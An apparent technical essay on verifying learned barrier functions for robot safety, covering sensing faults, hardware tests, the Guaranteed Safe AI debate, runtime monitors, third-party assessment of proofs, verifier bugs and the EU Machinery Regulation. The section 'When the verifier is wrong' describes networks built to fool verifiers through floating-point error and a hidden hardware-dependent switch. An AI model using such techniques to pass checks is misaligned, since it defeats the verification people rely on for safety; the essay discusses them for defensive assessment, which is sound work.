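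No margin protects a person the sensors fail to detect. The robot can drive at them while $h$ stays large and the log looks normal. Only an independent measurement, such as motion capture during tests or a separate laser scanner in service, can reveal the missed detection.

### Constraints that conflict

Suppose the braking robot carries a tall stack of boxes that topples if the robot brakes harder than 1.2 m/s². The barrier function for the person and the braking limit for the boxes may each be valid alone, but in some states no command satisfies both. For example, when the robot is 5.53 m from the person and moving at 4 m/s, the barrier function requires almost 1.5 m/s² of braking, which would topple the boxes.

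The log shows when the optimisation program found no solution or how far it had to relax a constraint. Each entry of either kind is a failed test, even if nobody was near the robot. To rule out the conflict, a verifier has to show that at every state some command satisfies all the constraints together. Kiss and colleagues derive a formula for checking this when both the state and the command are limited. The robot with the boxes can be fixed by using a deceleration of 1.2 m/s² in the barrier function, which increases the braking distance to 6.9 m.

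If constraints can still conflict, the designer has to decide which takes priority. *Safety Control of a Hyper-redundant Robot via Adaptive Weighted Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a method that adjusts each command for one constraint after another and repeats the sequence ten times. It handles collision avoidance last so that no later adjustment can override it. This protects the robot only if its motors can still carry out the final command.

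Relying on the filter may be unsafe once the robot has left the protected region. Bhave and Khound started their simplest simulated vehicle from 262 states in which braking alone would have prevented a collision. With the learned barrier function in control, the vehicle collided 22 times, always from states that the function had placed outside the protected region. The software therefore needs a rule for when to stop using the filter.

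A conflict between safety and the task can leave the robot stuck. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested a handwritten barrier function in 300 simulated flights among 12 to 28 obstacles. The quadrotor never collided, but every unsuccessful flight ended with the quadrotor stopped at the edge of an obstacle. A wheeled robot can wait there for help, but a drone has to keep hovering and eventually runs out of battery.

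### Commands the machine does not carry out

Worn brakes, a weak battery or an overheated motor can prevent the robot from carrying out a correct command. The log resembles the one from the slippery floor because the robot slows less than it should in both cases. If the wheels slow down as commanded but the robot doesn't, the tyres are sliding, whereas if the wheels also slow too little, the brakes are weak. A hard braking test at the start of each shift would catch worn brakes before anyone depends on them.

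Sliding tyres also cause a sensing error. A robot that calculates its speed from wheel rotation will underestimate it during a slide, so $h$ is too high just when braking is weakest. Engineers who test each fault separately would miss this combination.

Legged robots have a further gap between command and motion. The filter usually works with a simplified model and sends the body a velocity, which another controller turns into forces at the joints. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a filter that tolerates some mismatch between the commanded velocity and the actual motion. Input-to-state safety means that how far the robot can stray outside the protected region depends on the size of this mismatch. The tests used a 100 kg humanoid doing tai chi movements and working under remote control, with a barrier function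 that engineers had written by hand.

### Hardware experiments

Researchers have used real robots to test several barrier methods that include a trained neural network. In some, the network represents the boundary between safe and unsafe states. In others, researchers write the boundary by hand, and the network predicts how the robot will deviate from the model.

*Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained a barrier function for a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to jump across a gap and stay upright afterwards. During training, a second network chose the disturbances most likely to make the robot fail. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) uses a network to mark the states from which a robot arm can no longer avoid breaking its limits or hitting itself. The researchers had to retrain the network after fitting a new gripper, because it changed the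 arm's shape.

For *SHIELD*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) recorded a Unitree G1 humanoid walking without obstacles and trained a network to predict how its motion differed from its commands. Their filter requires the barrier condition to hold on average over these predicted differences. They use this to bound the probability that the robot leaves the safe set within a given number of steps. The bound depends on the variance of the barrier function $h$, which they estimated from the recordings, and on a limit on how far $h$ can fall below its expected value, which they based on the longest step the robot takes. Both values could be wrong on ground unlike that in the recordings.

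*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) tests a similar filter that does not use a learned barrier. A Go2 robot had to walk along a three-metre course with a sideways slope and slippery plates. The robot slid out of the safe set both with no filter and with a standard filter that assumed no disturbance.

| Work | Hardware test | Result | Compared with | Verified or tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
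| Oh and colleagues | Go2 jumping a 25 cm gap | Landed and stayed safe | Two other filters, in simulation | Tested; the theorem covers the exact function, not the network |
| *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* | Arm avoiding itself, in three experiments, and moving obstacles | Reached its target without hitting itself | Same arm without the self-collision constraint | Tested |
| Yang and colleagues | G1 walking around obstacles and people | Consistently did better than the standard filter | Standard barrier filter | Tested; the probability limit uses estimates from data |
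| *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* | Go2 on a slippery slope | Succeeded in 4 of 5 runs | Standard barrier filter; no filter | Tested; the probability limit assumes simple equations of motion |

These are useful demonstrations but weak evidence about failure rates. After four successes in five runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as two in three, at 95% confidence. The jumping experiment shows that the learned behaviour works on a real robot, but the evidence that the new filter beats the alternatives comes from simulation.

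Some of the tests were also easier than real work because external cameras tracked the robot on the slippery slope and the drone in *Neural Barriers*. A warehouse robot has to find people with its own sensors, as Yang and colleagues' humanoid did.

In one version, the drone's network kept training during flight on up to a minute of recent data to adapt to wind, so a proof about the network installed before take-off doesn't automatically apply to the network in use a minute later. Another version trained its network beforehand on two recorded flights of 150 seconds each, which leaves a fixed network to check.

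Wan and colleagues found that earlier work also lacked a proof. In that work, So and colleagues had shown how to derive a valid barrier function from an existing controller, but in their experiments they approximated the function with a neural network. An approximation needs a separate check that it satisfies the barrier condition, and they did not include one. Tan and colleagues include a check of this kind in their own work on such functions.

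### Can anyone prove the model?

The difficulty of connecting a proof to a real machine is also central to a wider dispute about AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems in safety-critical roles should come with quantitative guarantees. Each guarantee would need a model of how the system affects its surroundings (a "world model"), a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier. A verified barrier function is a small example, with the robot's equations of motion as the world model and the safe set as the specification.

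They argue that testing alone cannot provide such guarantees, because it assumes that later conditions will resemble the tests. A self-driving car might complete a million miles safely and then face human drivers who have learned to drive more aggressively around it. They also grade verifiers from 0 to 10. The handwritten proof for the braking robot would earn the top grade, which is for proofs short enough for people to read and check, even though the robot hits the person on the polished floor.

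The critics' main objection is that a proof may not apply to the real robot. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that a proof can cover only a model of the world, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe systems, replied in the comments that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events. He added that engineers have built formal models on these laws and could design new systems to be provably safe. Another commenter answered that engineers use approximations specific to each application and overbuild their systems to cover the effects they cannot calculate.

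The braking robot partly supports both sides. Its proof is sound and useful, but it relies on an engineer who measures the warehouse floor's grip, rather than deriving it from basic physics, and then uses a lower number. The proof applies to the real robot because of this safety margin, which depends on someone having measured the most slippery part of the floor.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to include a set of possible behaviours rather than one exact prediction, and the verifier can check all of them. They suggest this for modelling people, and the braking robot's claim already does it by covering any approach speed up to 1.5 m/s. The model is safe to use if the real behaviour is in the set.

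The set may have to be so large that the guarantee becomes useless. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that conservative models can avoid this. The claim holds for the braking robot, since allowing for the polished floor and the delay adds only 1.5 m to the distance at which it must brake. But each further allowance adds to that distance. If people may run at 3 m/s on the polished floor, the robot has to brake more than 13 m away. A humanoid in a crowd might have no permitted movement.

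Another reply is that a guarantee doesn't have to promise zero failures. Martinez Suñe points out that the specification can include a probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a behaviour proved safe for $n$ steps stays safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The braking robot takes 72,000 steps an hour, so with a one-in-a-million chance of model error per step, the guaranteed chance of a safe hour is only 93%. Guaranteeing fewer than one failure in a million hours would require an error probability of about one in 70 billion per step. The real risk is probably much lower than this bound, because most model errors happen when nobody is near, but showing this takes more evidence about the site.

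Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write down the value assumed for the floor's grip, but it doesn't help to find the correct value. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must live in a world that can be modelled accurately enough. That may be a fair answer for very capable AI, but a warehouse robot can injure someone without any plan.

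Learning the model from data doesn't guarantee that the proof applies to the real robot either. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of such models, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate predictions alone do not show that a model is safe to use. A learned model of the braking robot could be accurate on almost every recorded step and still be wrong about emergency stops, which are rare in the recordings. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI systems could learn models with measurable error and detect departures from their specifications, but presents this as a vision for future research.

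A British research programme was going to test the proposal on physical systems. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2025) described it as a £59 million effort to manage such systems with quantitative guarantees. In November 2025 ARIA widened the aim to include software and hardware verification. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) gives the reason that general AI had advanced faster than expected, not that modelling physical systems had failed. The programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), puts cybersecurity first and lists "robotics in human environments" among possible applications. The programme ends in late 2027, so it may not produce evidence about robots near people.

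### Monitoring the assumptions

Even if nobody can prove that the model is right, the robot can check for signs that it is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such monitoring for self-driving cars, with a backup action when an assumption fails. Monitoring is useful even with a proof, because every proof depends on conditions. The braking robot is safe if its brakes deliver 1.5 m/s², and a monitor can check whether they do. The commenter who dismissed conservative models approved of monitoring but called it pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee, which overlooks these conditions.

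Some checks are simple comparisons, such as measured braking against the assumed minimum, or the age of each sensor reading against the permitted delay. Others have to separate a real change from random noise. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) proposes a statistical monitor for barrier functions whose expected value never rises as long as the model is right. (High values mean danger here, the opposite of $h$.)

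Such a monitor can use Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory. Suppose the function is never negative and starts at 1. If the model is right, the function has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a monitor that raises the alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long it runs and however often it checks. An ordinary statistical test repeated at every step would eventually raise a false alarm.

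The monitor can still detect a problem too late. On the polished floor, the robot is already 4 m from the person and braking as hard as it can when the monitor measures a deceleration of only 1.5 m/s². By then, no backup action can prevent the collision. The robot's braking has to be tested earlier, for example with a hard stop in an empty aisle before the shift begins, and again when the floor changes.

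## Letting an outside assessor check the evidence

A developer with a proof, test results and brake measurements still has to convince an assessor who has no reason to trust them. The assessor has to repeat the work, not just read a report of the results, and needs the following material to do so.

| Material | What the assessor does with it |
|---|---|
| Written claim | Compares its ranges and limits with those in the proof |
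| Network file, with all weights | Reruns the proof and searches for counterexamples |
| Model, with brake tests and residual logs | Checks that the braking in the model is the lowest anyone measured |
| Verifier, with its version and settings | Repeats the run and looks for a time limit or tolerance that affects the result |
| Filter code, and the computer it runs on | Confirms that the robot runs the verified network |

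Developers may treat the weights as a trade secret, in which case the assessor can work on the developer's premises, on a computer that the assessor controls. If the developer only lets the assessor submit states and read the outputs, the assessor can count violations in a sample but can't check a proof.

### Five checks in order

The assessor first compares the verifier's input with the written claim, then reruns the proof. The rerun catches a result that belongs to an older network, or a run that stopped before it had covered every cell, but it repeats any mistake in the input. If the developer entered 2 m/s² of braking for a robot that manages only 1.5 m/s² on a polished floor, the rerun still succeeds.

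Checking the evidence takes minutes for small systems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest in which the organisers run verifiers on the same problems. Twelve of the problems concern learned functions much like barrier functions, for systems with two to six state variables. Each file combines the function, the model and a fixed controller, and the time limits average about 90 seconds.

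Next, the assessor repeats the proof with a different verifier. Six of the twelve functions were valid and six were invalid, and the tools differed widely in how many they could settle. The last column covers all 3,373 problems in the main track, though some tools did not attempt every problem.

| Verifier | Valid functions proved, of 6 | Violations found, of 6 | Wrong results on the 12 | Wrong results in the main track |
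|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 6 | 6 | 0 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| ACT | 3 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| NNV | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| N2v | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| nnenum | 0 | 3 | 1 | 58 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 6 | 955 |

Agreement between two tools is weaker evidence if they share code. SuperSimple computes its bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN, and N2v is a new version of NNV by the same group. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT would make a better pair, since different teams wrote them and they enclose the network's output in different ways. The assessor also has to find out what "verified" means for each tool. SobolBox samples the network, searches for extreme outputs, and reports the property as verified if those outputs satisfy it. Its developer calls such results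 "high-confidence but unsound".

The assessor then searches for counterexamples with a program that starts from thousands of states and moves each one in the direction that lowers the left side of the barrier condition fastest. If the program finds a violation, anyone can confirm it by calculating the condition at that state. If the claim had supposedly been proved, the violation also shows that the verifier is faulty or its input was wrong. The search takes little expertise. SuperSimple, a minimal tool built partly to show what non-experts can achieve, found all six violations but proved none of the valid functions. An assessor with modest skills could therefore reject many bad barrier functions without being able to confirm a good one.

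For the fourth check, the assessor uses data the developer has never seen. If there is no proof, the assessor runs the holdout test on the final network. If there is a proof, testing random states adds little, and secret tests of the model are more useful. For example, the assessor could choose the floor surfaces, loads and approach speeds for a day of braking tests and compare the results with the model's predictions. Each repair requires a new secret test, and repeating the braking tests takes far more work than drawing new random states.

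Finally, the assessor checks that the robot runs the network that was verified. Comparing digital fingerprints, short codes that change if any part of a file changes, shows whether versions have been mixed up. But developers often train a network in one program, export it to another format for the verifier and convert it again for the robot. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) warns that each conversion can change the calculation, for example by changing the padding or preprocessing. Suppose the braking robot's network was built to take the distance divided by 25, so that it lies between 0 and 1, but the robot's software supplies it in metres. The network still returns a number, but the proof doesn't cover it.

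To catch such errors, the assessor can run the same few thousand states through the verified file and through the robot's own computer. The results will rarely agree to the last digit. *TAO* (2025) presents a protocol that sets an acceptable error for each operation in the network. If two parties disagree by more than that, the protocol narrows the dispute to a single operation, which they can recompute. The barrier condition should hold with a margin larger than any remaining difference.

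### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a complicated program that calculates with rounded numbers, and one false "verified" result can let an invalid barrier function through. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ evaluates to 0 in single precision, the format most networks use, and to 1 in double precision. Subtracting first gives 1 in both formats, so the order of operations also matters.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, systematically exploited floating-point errors. They tested MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to prove that slight changes to an image cannot alter how a network classifies it. They adjusted the brightness of an image until MIPVerify only just accepted this claim. Then they took a slightly changed image, close to the limit of the allowed change, and randomly nudged its pixels by up to two ten-millionths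 of the brightness range at a time. Some of the resulting images changed class, although the verifier had ruled this out. A barrier condition that holds with almost no margin is open to the same kind of error.

They also built networks whose weights led another verifier, CROWN, to accept false claims. This matters to an assessor because the developer supplies the weights. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built a network with a hidden switch that responds to the precision or order of the calculations. The network behaves well according to the verifier's mathematics but badly on the target hardware. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the robot doesn't calculate exactly. The switch depends on the hardware rather than on a rare input, so comparing outputs on the robot's own computer has a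 good chance of exposing it.

Ordinary bugs are probably a bigger problem than sabotage. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition returned at least one wrong result, counting false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that processes them. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes two tools that lost points only because their answers were in an unexpected format.

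The count can also miss errors, since most of the problems have no answer key. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a counterexample, so a false proof goes unnoticed if no tool finds one. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set of image-recognition networks, but these later turned out to be unsound because of an issue with an external solver. In 2026 ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in that set, while the next best tool managed 123. Nobody found a violation, but the competition's scoring can't confirm that ACT's proofs are all sound.

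Even a counterexample can be ambiguous. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports counterexamples that violated a property on one computer and satisfied it on another. When the organisers allowed for this with a tolerance of one millionth, they accepted more counterexamples. These contradicted more proofs, and the number of wrong results rose from 62 to 495. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that works only within the tolerance no longer counts against another tool's proof.

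Secret test problems can expose a verifier's mistakes. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at 206 chosen points and correct ones nearly everywhere else, so that the usual attacks would not find the errors. They mixed in ordinary problems to keep verifier developers from guessing which networks were faulty. The tests revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. α,β-CROWN also gave its only wrong result in the 2026 competition on a version of this benchmark.

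An assessor can also test a verifier by giving it a barrier function known to be invalid. For the balancing machine with the weak motor, $h = 1 - x^2$ violates the barrier condition only at leans above about 0.95. If a verifier accepts this function, the assessor should not rely on that verifier's other results.

### Proofs that a small program can check

If a verifier supplies a proof that a simpler program can check, the assessor doesn't have to trust the verifier. The idea goes back to *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s. In their scheme, a computer accepted a program from an untrusted source only after checking a proof of safety that came with it, so it didn't matter who had written the program or the proof.

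*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) applies this idea to software that contains neural networks. It calls a direct proof that a mature verifier is correct "close to infeasible", because such verifiers are large and complex. The alternative works only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and provides strong guarantees.

The balancing machine with the stronger motor shows why checking is easier. Let $y$ be the left side of its barrier condition, $1 + 3x - 3x^2$. For leans between 0.5 and 1, the curve lies above the straight line joining its endpoints, so

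$$y \ge 2.5 - 1.5x.$$

The proof also supplies a multiplier, 1.5, for the limit $x \le 1$. The checker multiplies to get $1.5x \le 1.5$ and combines this with the bound to get $y \ge 1$. A violation would need $y < 0$, so there is none in this cell. Finding multipliers for a network with thousands of neurons can take a long search, but checking them takes only simple arithmetic. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

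*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a checker for proofs structured as trees, whose branches follow the verifier's splits. The checker confirms that the tree starts from the user's question, that each intermediate bound follows from a permitted rule, and that every branch ends in a contradiction. The check fails if rounding errors led the verifier to a false claim. It can also fail when the claim is true but the verifier's proof is flawed, so a failed check does not show that the barrier function is invalid.

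Checking a proof takes little computation compared with producing one. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time needed to check one kind of proof grows only in proportion to the proof's size, even with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that proofs tend to be large, and that the verifier has to switch off some of its shortcuts to produce them. VNN-COMP's organisers describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal.

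The checker can contain bugs as well. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's checker uses rounded arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote that checker in Imandra, a language that also let them prove it correct, including its use of Farkas's lemma. George and colleagues use the theorem prover Lean to check results from outside verifiers against the same definition they use to run the network, but they have not proved their fast graphics-card routines correct.

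Part of a verifier can also be proved correct. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) proved that the algorithm the verifier VeRAPAk uses to split a problem into smaller regions is correct and always finishes. A cell-splitting proof of the barrier condition depends on such a component to leave no gaps.

### How safety standards treat the tools

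Functional safety standards already have rules for software tools, which they call *tool qualification*. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, classifies tools by what an error in them could do. A text editor for design documents is in the lowest class, T1. A verifier would be in T2, because an error in it can leave a defect undiscovered but can't introduce one. A compiler is in T3, because its output runs on the robot. The standard requires an analysis of how T2 and T3 tools could fail, and for T3 tools it also requires evidence that they meet their specifications.

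This ranking fits learned barrier functions poorly. For conventional software, a test program is one safeguard among several, including engineers who read the code. Nobody can read a neural network that way, so the verifier may provide most of the evidence. Under ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, how much qualification a tool needs also depends on whether a later step would catch its mistakes. By that reasoning, a verifier needs little qualification if an independent checker examines every proof, and the assessor should concentrate on the checker.

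Sjoerd van der Zwaan of Solid Sands, which sells compiler tests, warns that a compiler's optimisations can change numerical results in ways that are invisible in the application. He recommends retesting compilers after every update. His company would profit from this, but the research on rounding errors supports his warning.

### What a checked proof leaves to people

If a reliable checker accepts the proof, the barrier condition holds for the model, regardless of who or what produced the proof, so AI-written tools could be acceptable too. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to build the verifier Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition with no wrong results. An assessor could have a second verifier built the same way.

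Someone still has to read the statement that the checker accepted. Suppose the braking robot measures its distance to a person from a scanner mounted 0.4 m behind its front bumper. The developer proves that this distance never falls below zero. The proof is correct, but the bumper hits the person when the measured distance is still 0.4 m. The checker has no information about the bumper, the brakes or the people in the warehouse.

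Machine checking still makes the assessor's job much smaller. The assessor can read a few pages of definitions and compare each one with a drawing, a measurement or the site itself, instead of examining the verifier's code. Machine checking helps less for a humanoid without a full proof, and the assessor has to judge how well the tests cover the robot's work.

### Who could do the checking

The developer's own safety team knows the robot and has the best access, but its employer wants to sell the product. IEC 61508 allows internal assessment in some cases. For a safety function comparable to performance level d, it calls for an assessor from at least a separate department if the technology is new or complex, as a learned barrier function would be. At a level comparable to e, it calls for an assessor from a separate organisation. Developers can find their own mistakes if they look for them.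 The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench for the competition, and the benchmark exposed bugs in the team's own verifier. But publishing a bug in a research tool is easier than delaying a product, and the US aviation regulator's reliance on Boeing employees is a well-known example of the risk in letting a developer's staff assess its product.

A testing company has experience with brakes, scanners and control systems, and can obtain access through its contract. Its weakness is that the developer chooses and pays it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied this problem in a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Auditors chosen and paid by the factories routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly assigned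 other auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. A testing company chosen and paid by a robot's developer has the same incentive to report favorable results. Repeating its work would take little effort where that means rerunning a proof.

University groups wrote most of the verifiers in the 2026 competition, so they have the mathematical skill. They don't depend on the developer's fee unless it funds their research, though they may favour their own tools. They are less likely to know how brakes wear, and a developer may hesitate to give its weights to people whose careers depend on publishing. They may also be unwilling to accept liability for an assessment or maintain it for the ten years a robot is in use.

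Public bodies can also have the skill. PyRAT comes mainly from CEA, a French public research organisation, and finished third in the competition with no wrong results. A public body doesn't need the developer's business, but it can't demand the weights unless a law gives it that power. PyRAT is also closed-source, so a checkable proof would help a manufacturer who disputed its result and could not inspect the program.

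Developers might object that only they understand their systems well enough to assess them, an objection that is stronger for the model than for the proof. No robot manufacturer entered the competition, which suggests that outsiders can assess a proof. Checking also takes less skill than designing, as the simple tool that found all six violations shows. But the engineers who built a humanoid know which joints overheat and which movements the simulator gets wrong, and an outsider might not think to ask about these. The assessor can require the engineers to disclose known faults and test results, but can't be sure that they have disclosed everything.

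Dividing the work would use each candidate's strengths. A university group or public body could check the proof, a testing company could measure the brakes, and people from the warehouse could review the safe set. Someone would then have to check that their findings fit together. Whoever checks the proof might confirm that the barrier function is valid for 1.5 m/s² of braking, and the testing company might measure 1.5 m/s² on a robot with new brakes, even though the claim requires that braking with worn ones.

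## Who must assess the robot in the European Union

A developer can divide the checking in this way or skip it, unless a law requires an outside assessment. For robots in the EU, that law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. From 20 January 2027, it applies to every machine that a manufacturer first supplies in the EU and to machines that a company builds for its own use. Launer and Karrasch (2026) point out in *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung* that there is no transition period. A robot built in December 2026 and first supplied in February 2027 must therefore meet the new rules, even if the manufacturer has sold the same model for years.

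The regulation requires outside assessment of some learned safety functions. Lawyers and testing companies disagree about whether this requirement covers networks that stop learning before the robot leaves the factory, which include most learned barrier functions.

### CE marking and self-assessment

The letters CE on a machine mean the manufacturer declares that the machine complies with EU law. Before adding them, the manufacturer must assess the risks, design the machine to meet the health and safety requirements in Annex III of the regulation, compile technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment. It then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the whole machine, even if it hired an outside assessor.

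For most machines, the manufacturer does the conformity assessment itself because, according to the European Parliament and Council, it knows the design and production process in detail. Annex I lists the exceptions, for which a *notified body* may have to take part. A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess certain products, and it must be independent of the companies whose products it assesses.

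| Place in Annex I | Example | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Not listed | A mobile robot without a learned safety function | The manufacturer |
| Part B | A laser scanner that detects people | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards for that product cover all the relevant requirements and it follows them; otherwise a notified body |
| Part A | A safety function with "self-evolving behaviour" | Always a notified body |

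A *harmonised standard* is one that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

### Learned safety functions in Annex I

Items 5 and 6 of Part A both apply to "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". Item 5 covers safety components sold separately, including software, so it would be relevant to a company that sells a learned safety filter to robot makers. Item 6 covers machines with such a system built in and would be relevant to a robot maker that trains its own filter.

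A robot maker that buys a component already assessed by a notified body doesn't need a second outside assessment just for installing it. It still has to make sure the component suits the robot, including its brakes.

Both items apply only to safety functions. A learned filter above a scanner is clearly not a safety function if the manufacturer's risk assessment does not rely on it to reduce risk. In the earlier warehouse example, however, the manufacturer relied on the learned filter to compensate for a scanner that occasionally fails. That filter reduces the risk, so it is arguably a safety function even with the scanner in place.

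Germany has an easier route for systems that only assist an operator. Beckers describes a test principle, GS-BAU-70, under which manufacturers can use AI for such systems without a rigorous proof of safety. This could suit a learned filter on a forklift with a driver, but not one on a driverless robot, which has no operator to assist.

If items 5 or 6 apply, the manufacturer can choose between three procedures:

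- In *EU type-examination*, the notified body examines the design and issues a certificate for that type. The manufacturer then makes sure that every robot it produces matches the type.
- In *full quality assurance*, the notified body assesses and monitors the manufacturer's system for designing, producing and testing its products.
- In *unit verification*, the notified body examines each machine individually.

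Type-examination suits a robot produced in large numbers with the same network, and unit verification suits a one-off machine. Full quality assurance may appeal to a company that often releases new designs, but the evidence for any one network then depends more on the company's own checks. In all three cases, the notified body's identification number follows the CE marking, so a buyer can see that a notified body took part.

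### What the control system and documents must contain

Annex III of the regulation sets out what the control system has to achieve, and the manufacturer has to show that it does. The regulation doesn't mention barrier functions or require a mathematical proof. Some duties apply to all machines, and others apply only to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy.

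| Duty in Annex III | What it could mean for the braking robot | Machines covered |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazards | Proof or test results for the barrier condition | All |
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings if this could create a hazard | Nobody on site can raise the assumed braking from 1.5 to 2 m/s², and the robot cannot retrain its network to allow more | All |
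| The machine must identify its safety software at all times | Version numbers and digital fingerprints for the network and filter | All |
| The machine must log new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload | A record of every replacement network | All |
| Users must be able to test safety functions, where applicable | Instructions for a hard-braking test | All |
| The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space | A limit on where the robot may drive | Self-evolving |
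| The machine must record data on its safety decisions, kept for one year | A log of the filter's inputs and outputs | Self-evolving |
| It must be possible to correct the machine at any time | A way to stop the robot and replace the network | Self-evolving |

The braking robot can easily keep the decision log. At each step it could store the distance, the speed, the value of $h$, the proposed command and the command the filter issued. At four bytes per number and 20 steps a second, a robot running continuously produces about 13 GB a year. An investigator would also need the raw camera or scanner data to find out why the distance was wrong, and storing that takes far more space. The regulation doesn't specify which data the log must include.

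Autonomous mobile machines also need a permanent means of supervision, such as remote control, according to Launer and Karrasch. Their safety functions must work without an operator's help.

Annex III accepts that the state of the art can make an objective unattainable, in which case the machine must come as close to it as possible. The duty to prevent hazards from logic errors therefore does not always require a perfect barrier function, as it would if read literally. A humanoid could still comply even if nobody can fully prove its barrier function valid. The maker of a simple wheeled robot has less leeway, because a verifier might determine in minutes whether the barrier function is valid. If that maker's file contains only test samples, an assessor could reasonably ask why.

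The manufacturer has to keep the technical documentation for at least ten years. National authorities can demand the source code or "programming logic" in that documentation if they need it to check compliance. Network weights hardly fit the regulation's definition of source code, which requires that humans can understand it, and the regulation doesn't define programming logic. This may not matter in practice, because the authorities can also demand all the information needed to demonstrate conformity. A manufacturer whose evidence is a proof about a particular network would find it hard to demonstrate conformity without providing the weights.

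### Is a frozen network self-evolving?

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company that sells assessments of this kind, argues that the phrase includes networks trained in advance and then frozen. It says the way learned systems are developed makes them hard to predict, whether or not they keep learning in use. Its list of affected systems includes networks trained by reinforcement learning, "even if 'frozen' post-training". Intertek refers to expert interpretations that support this reading but doesn't identify them.

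The regulation's stated purpose supports Intertek's reading. The European Parliament and Council say they included these systems because of their "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A frozen barrier function still depends on its training data and is as opaque as one that is still learning. The braking robot's network could be wrong in a small region of states, and freezing it would leave that error in place.

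Another argument for the broad reading is practical. If items 5 and 6 covered only networks that keep learning after sale, they would apply to very few products that anyone could lawfully sell, because Annex III already forbids a machine to change its own safety settings in ways that could create a hazard. DGUV Test, the testing network of Germany's statutory accident insurers, similarly holds that systems that learn continuously must have no dangerous influence on safety functions. The items would still cover some products, such as a robot that could learn to assume that people walk faster than expected, but never slower.

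Launer and Karrasch take the narrower view that the rules do not cover a system that is already fully trained and no longer develops. They work for the law firm Osborne Clarke and advise machinery manufacturers, who would save money under this reading, just as Intertek would gain business from the broad one.

The regulation's wording gives some support to the view that a frozen network is not self-evolving. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. On Intertek's reading, practically every trained network is self-evolving, which would make the second property almost redundant. Annex III also requires manufacturers to consider hazards that could arise during the machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen network does not evolve in this way.

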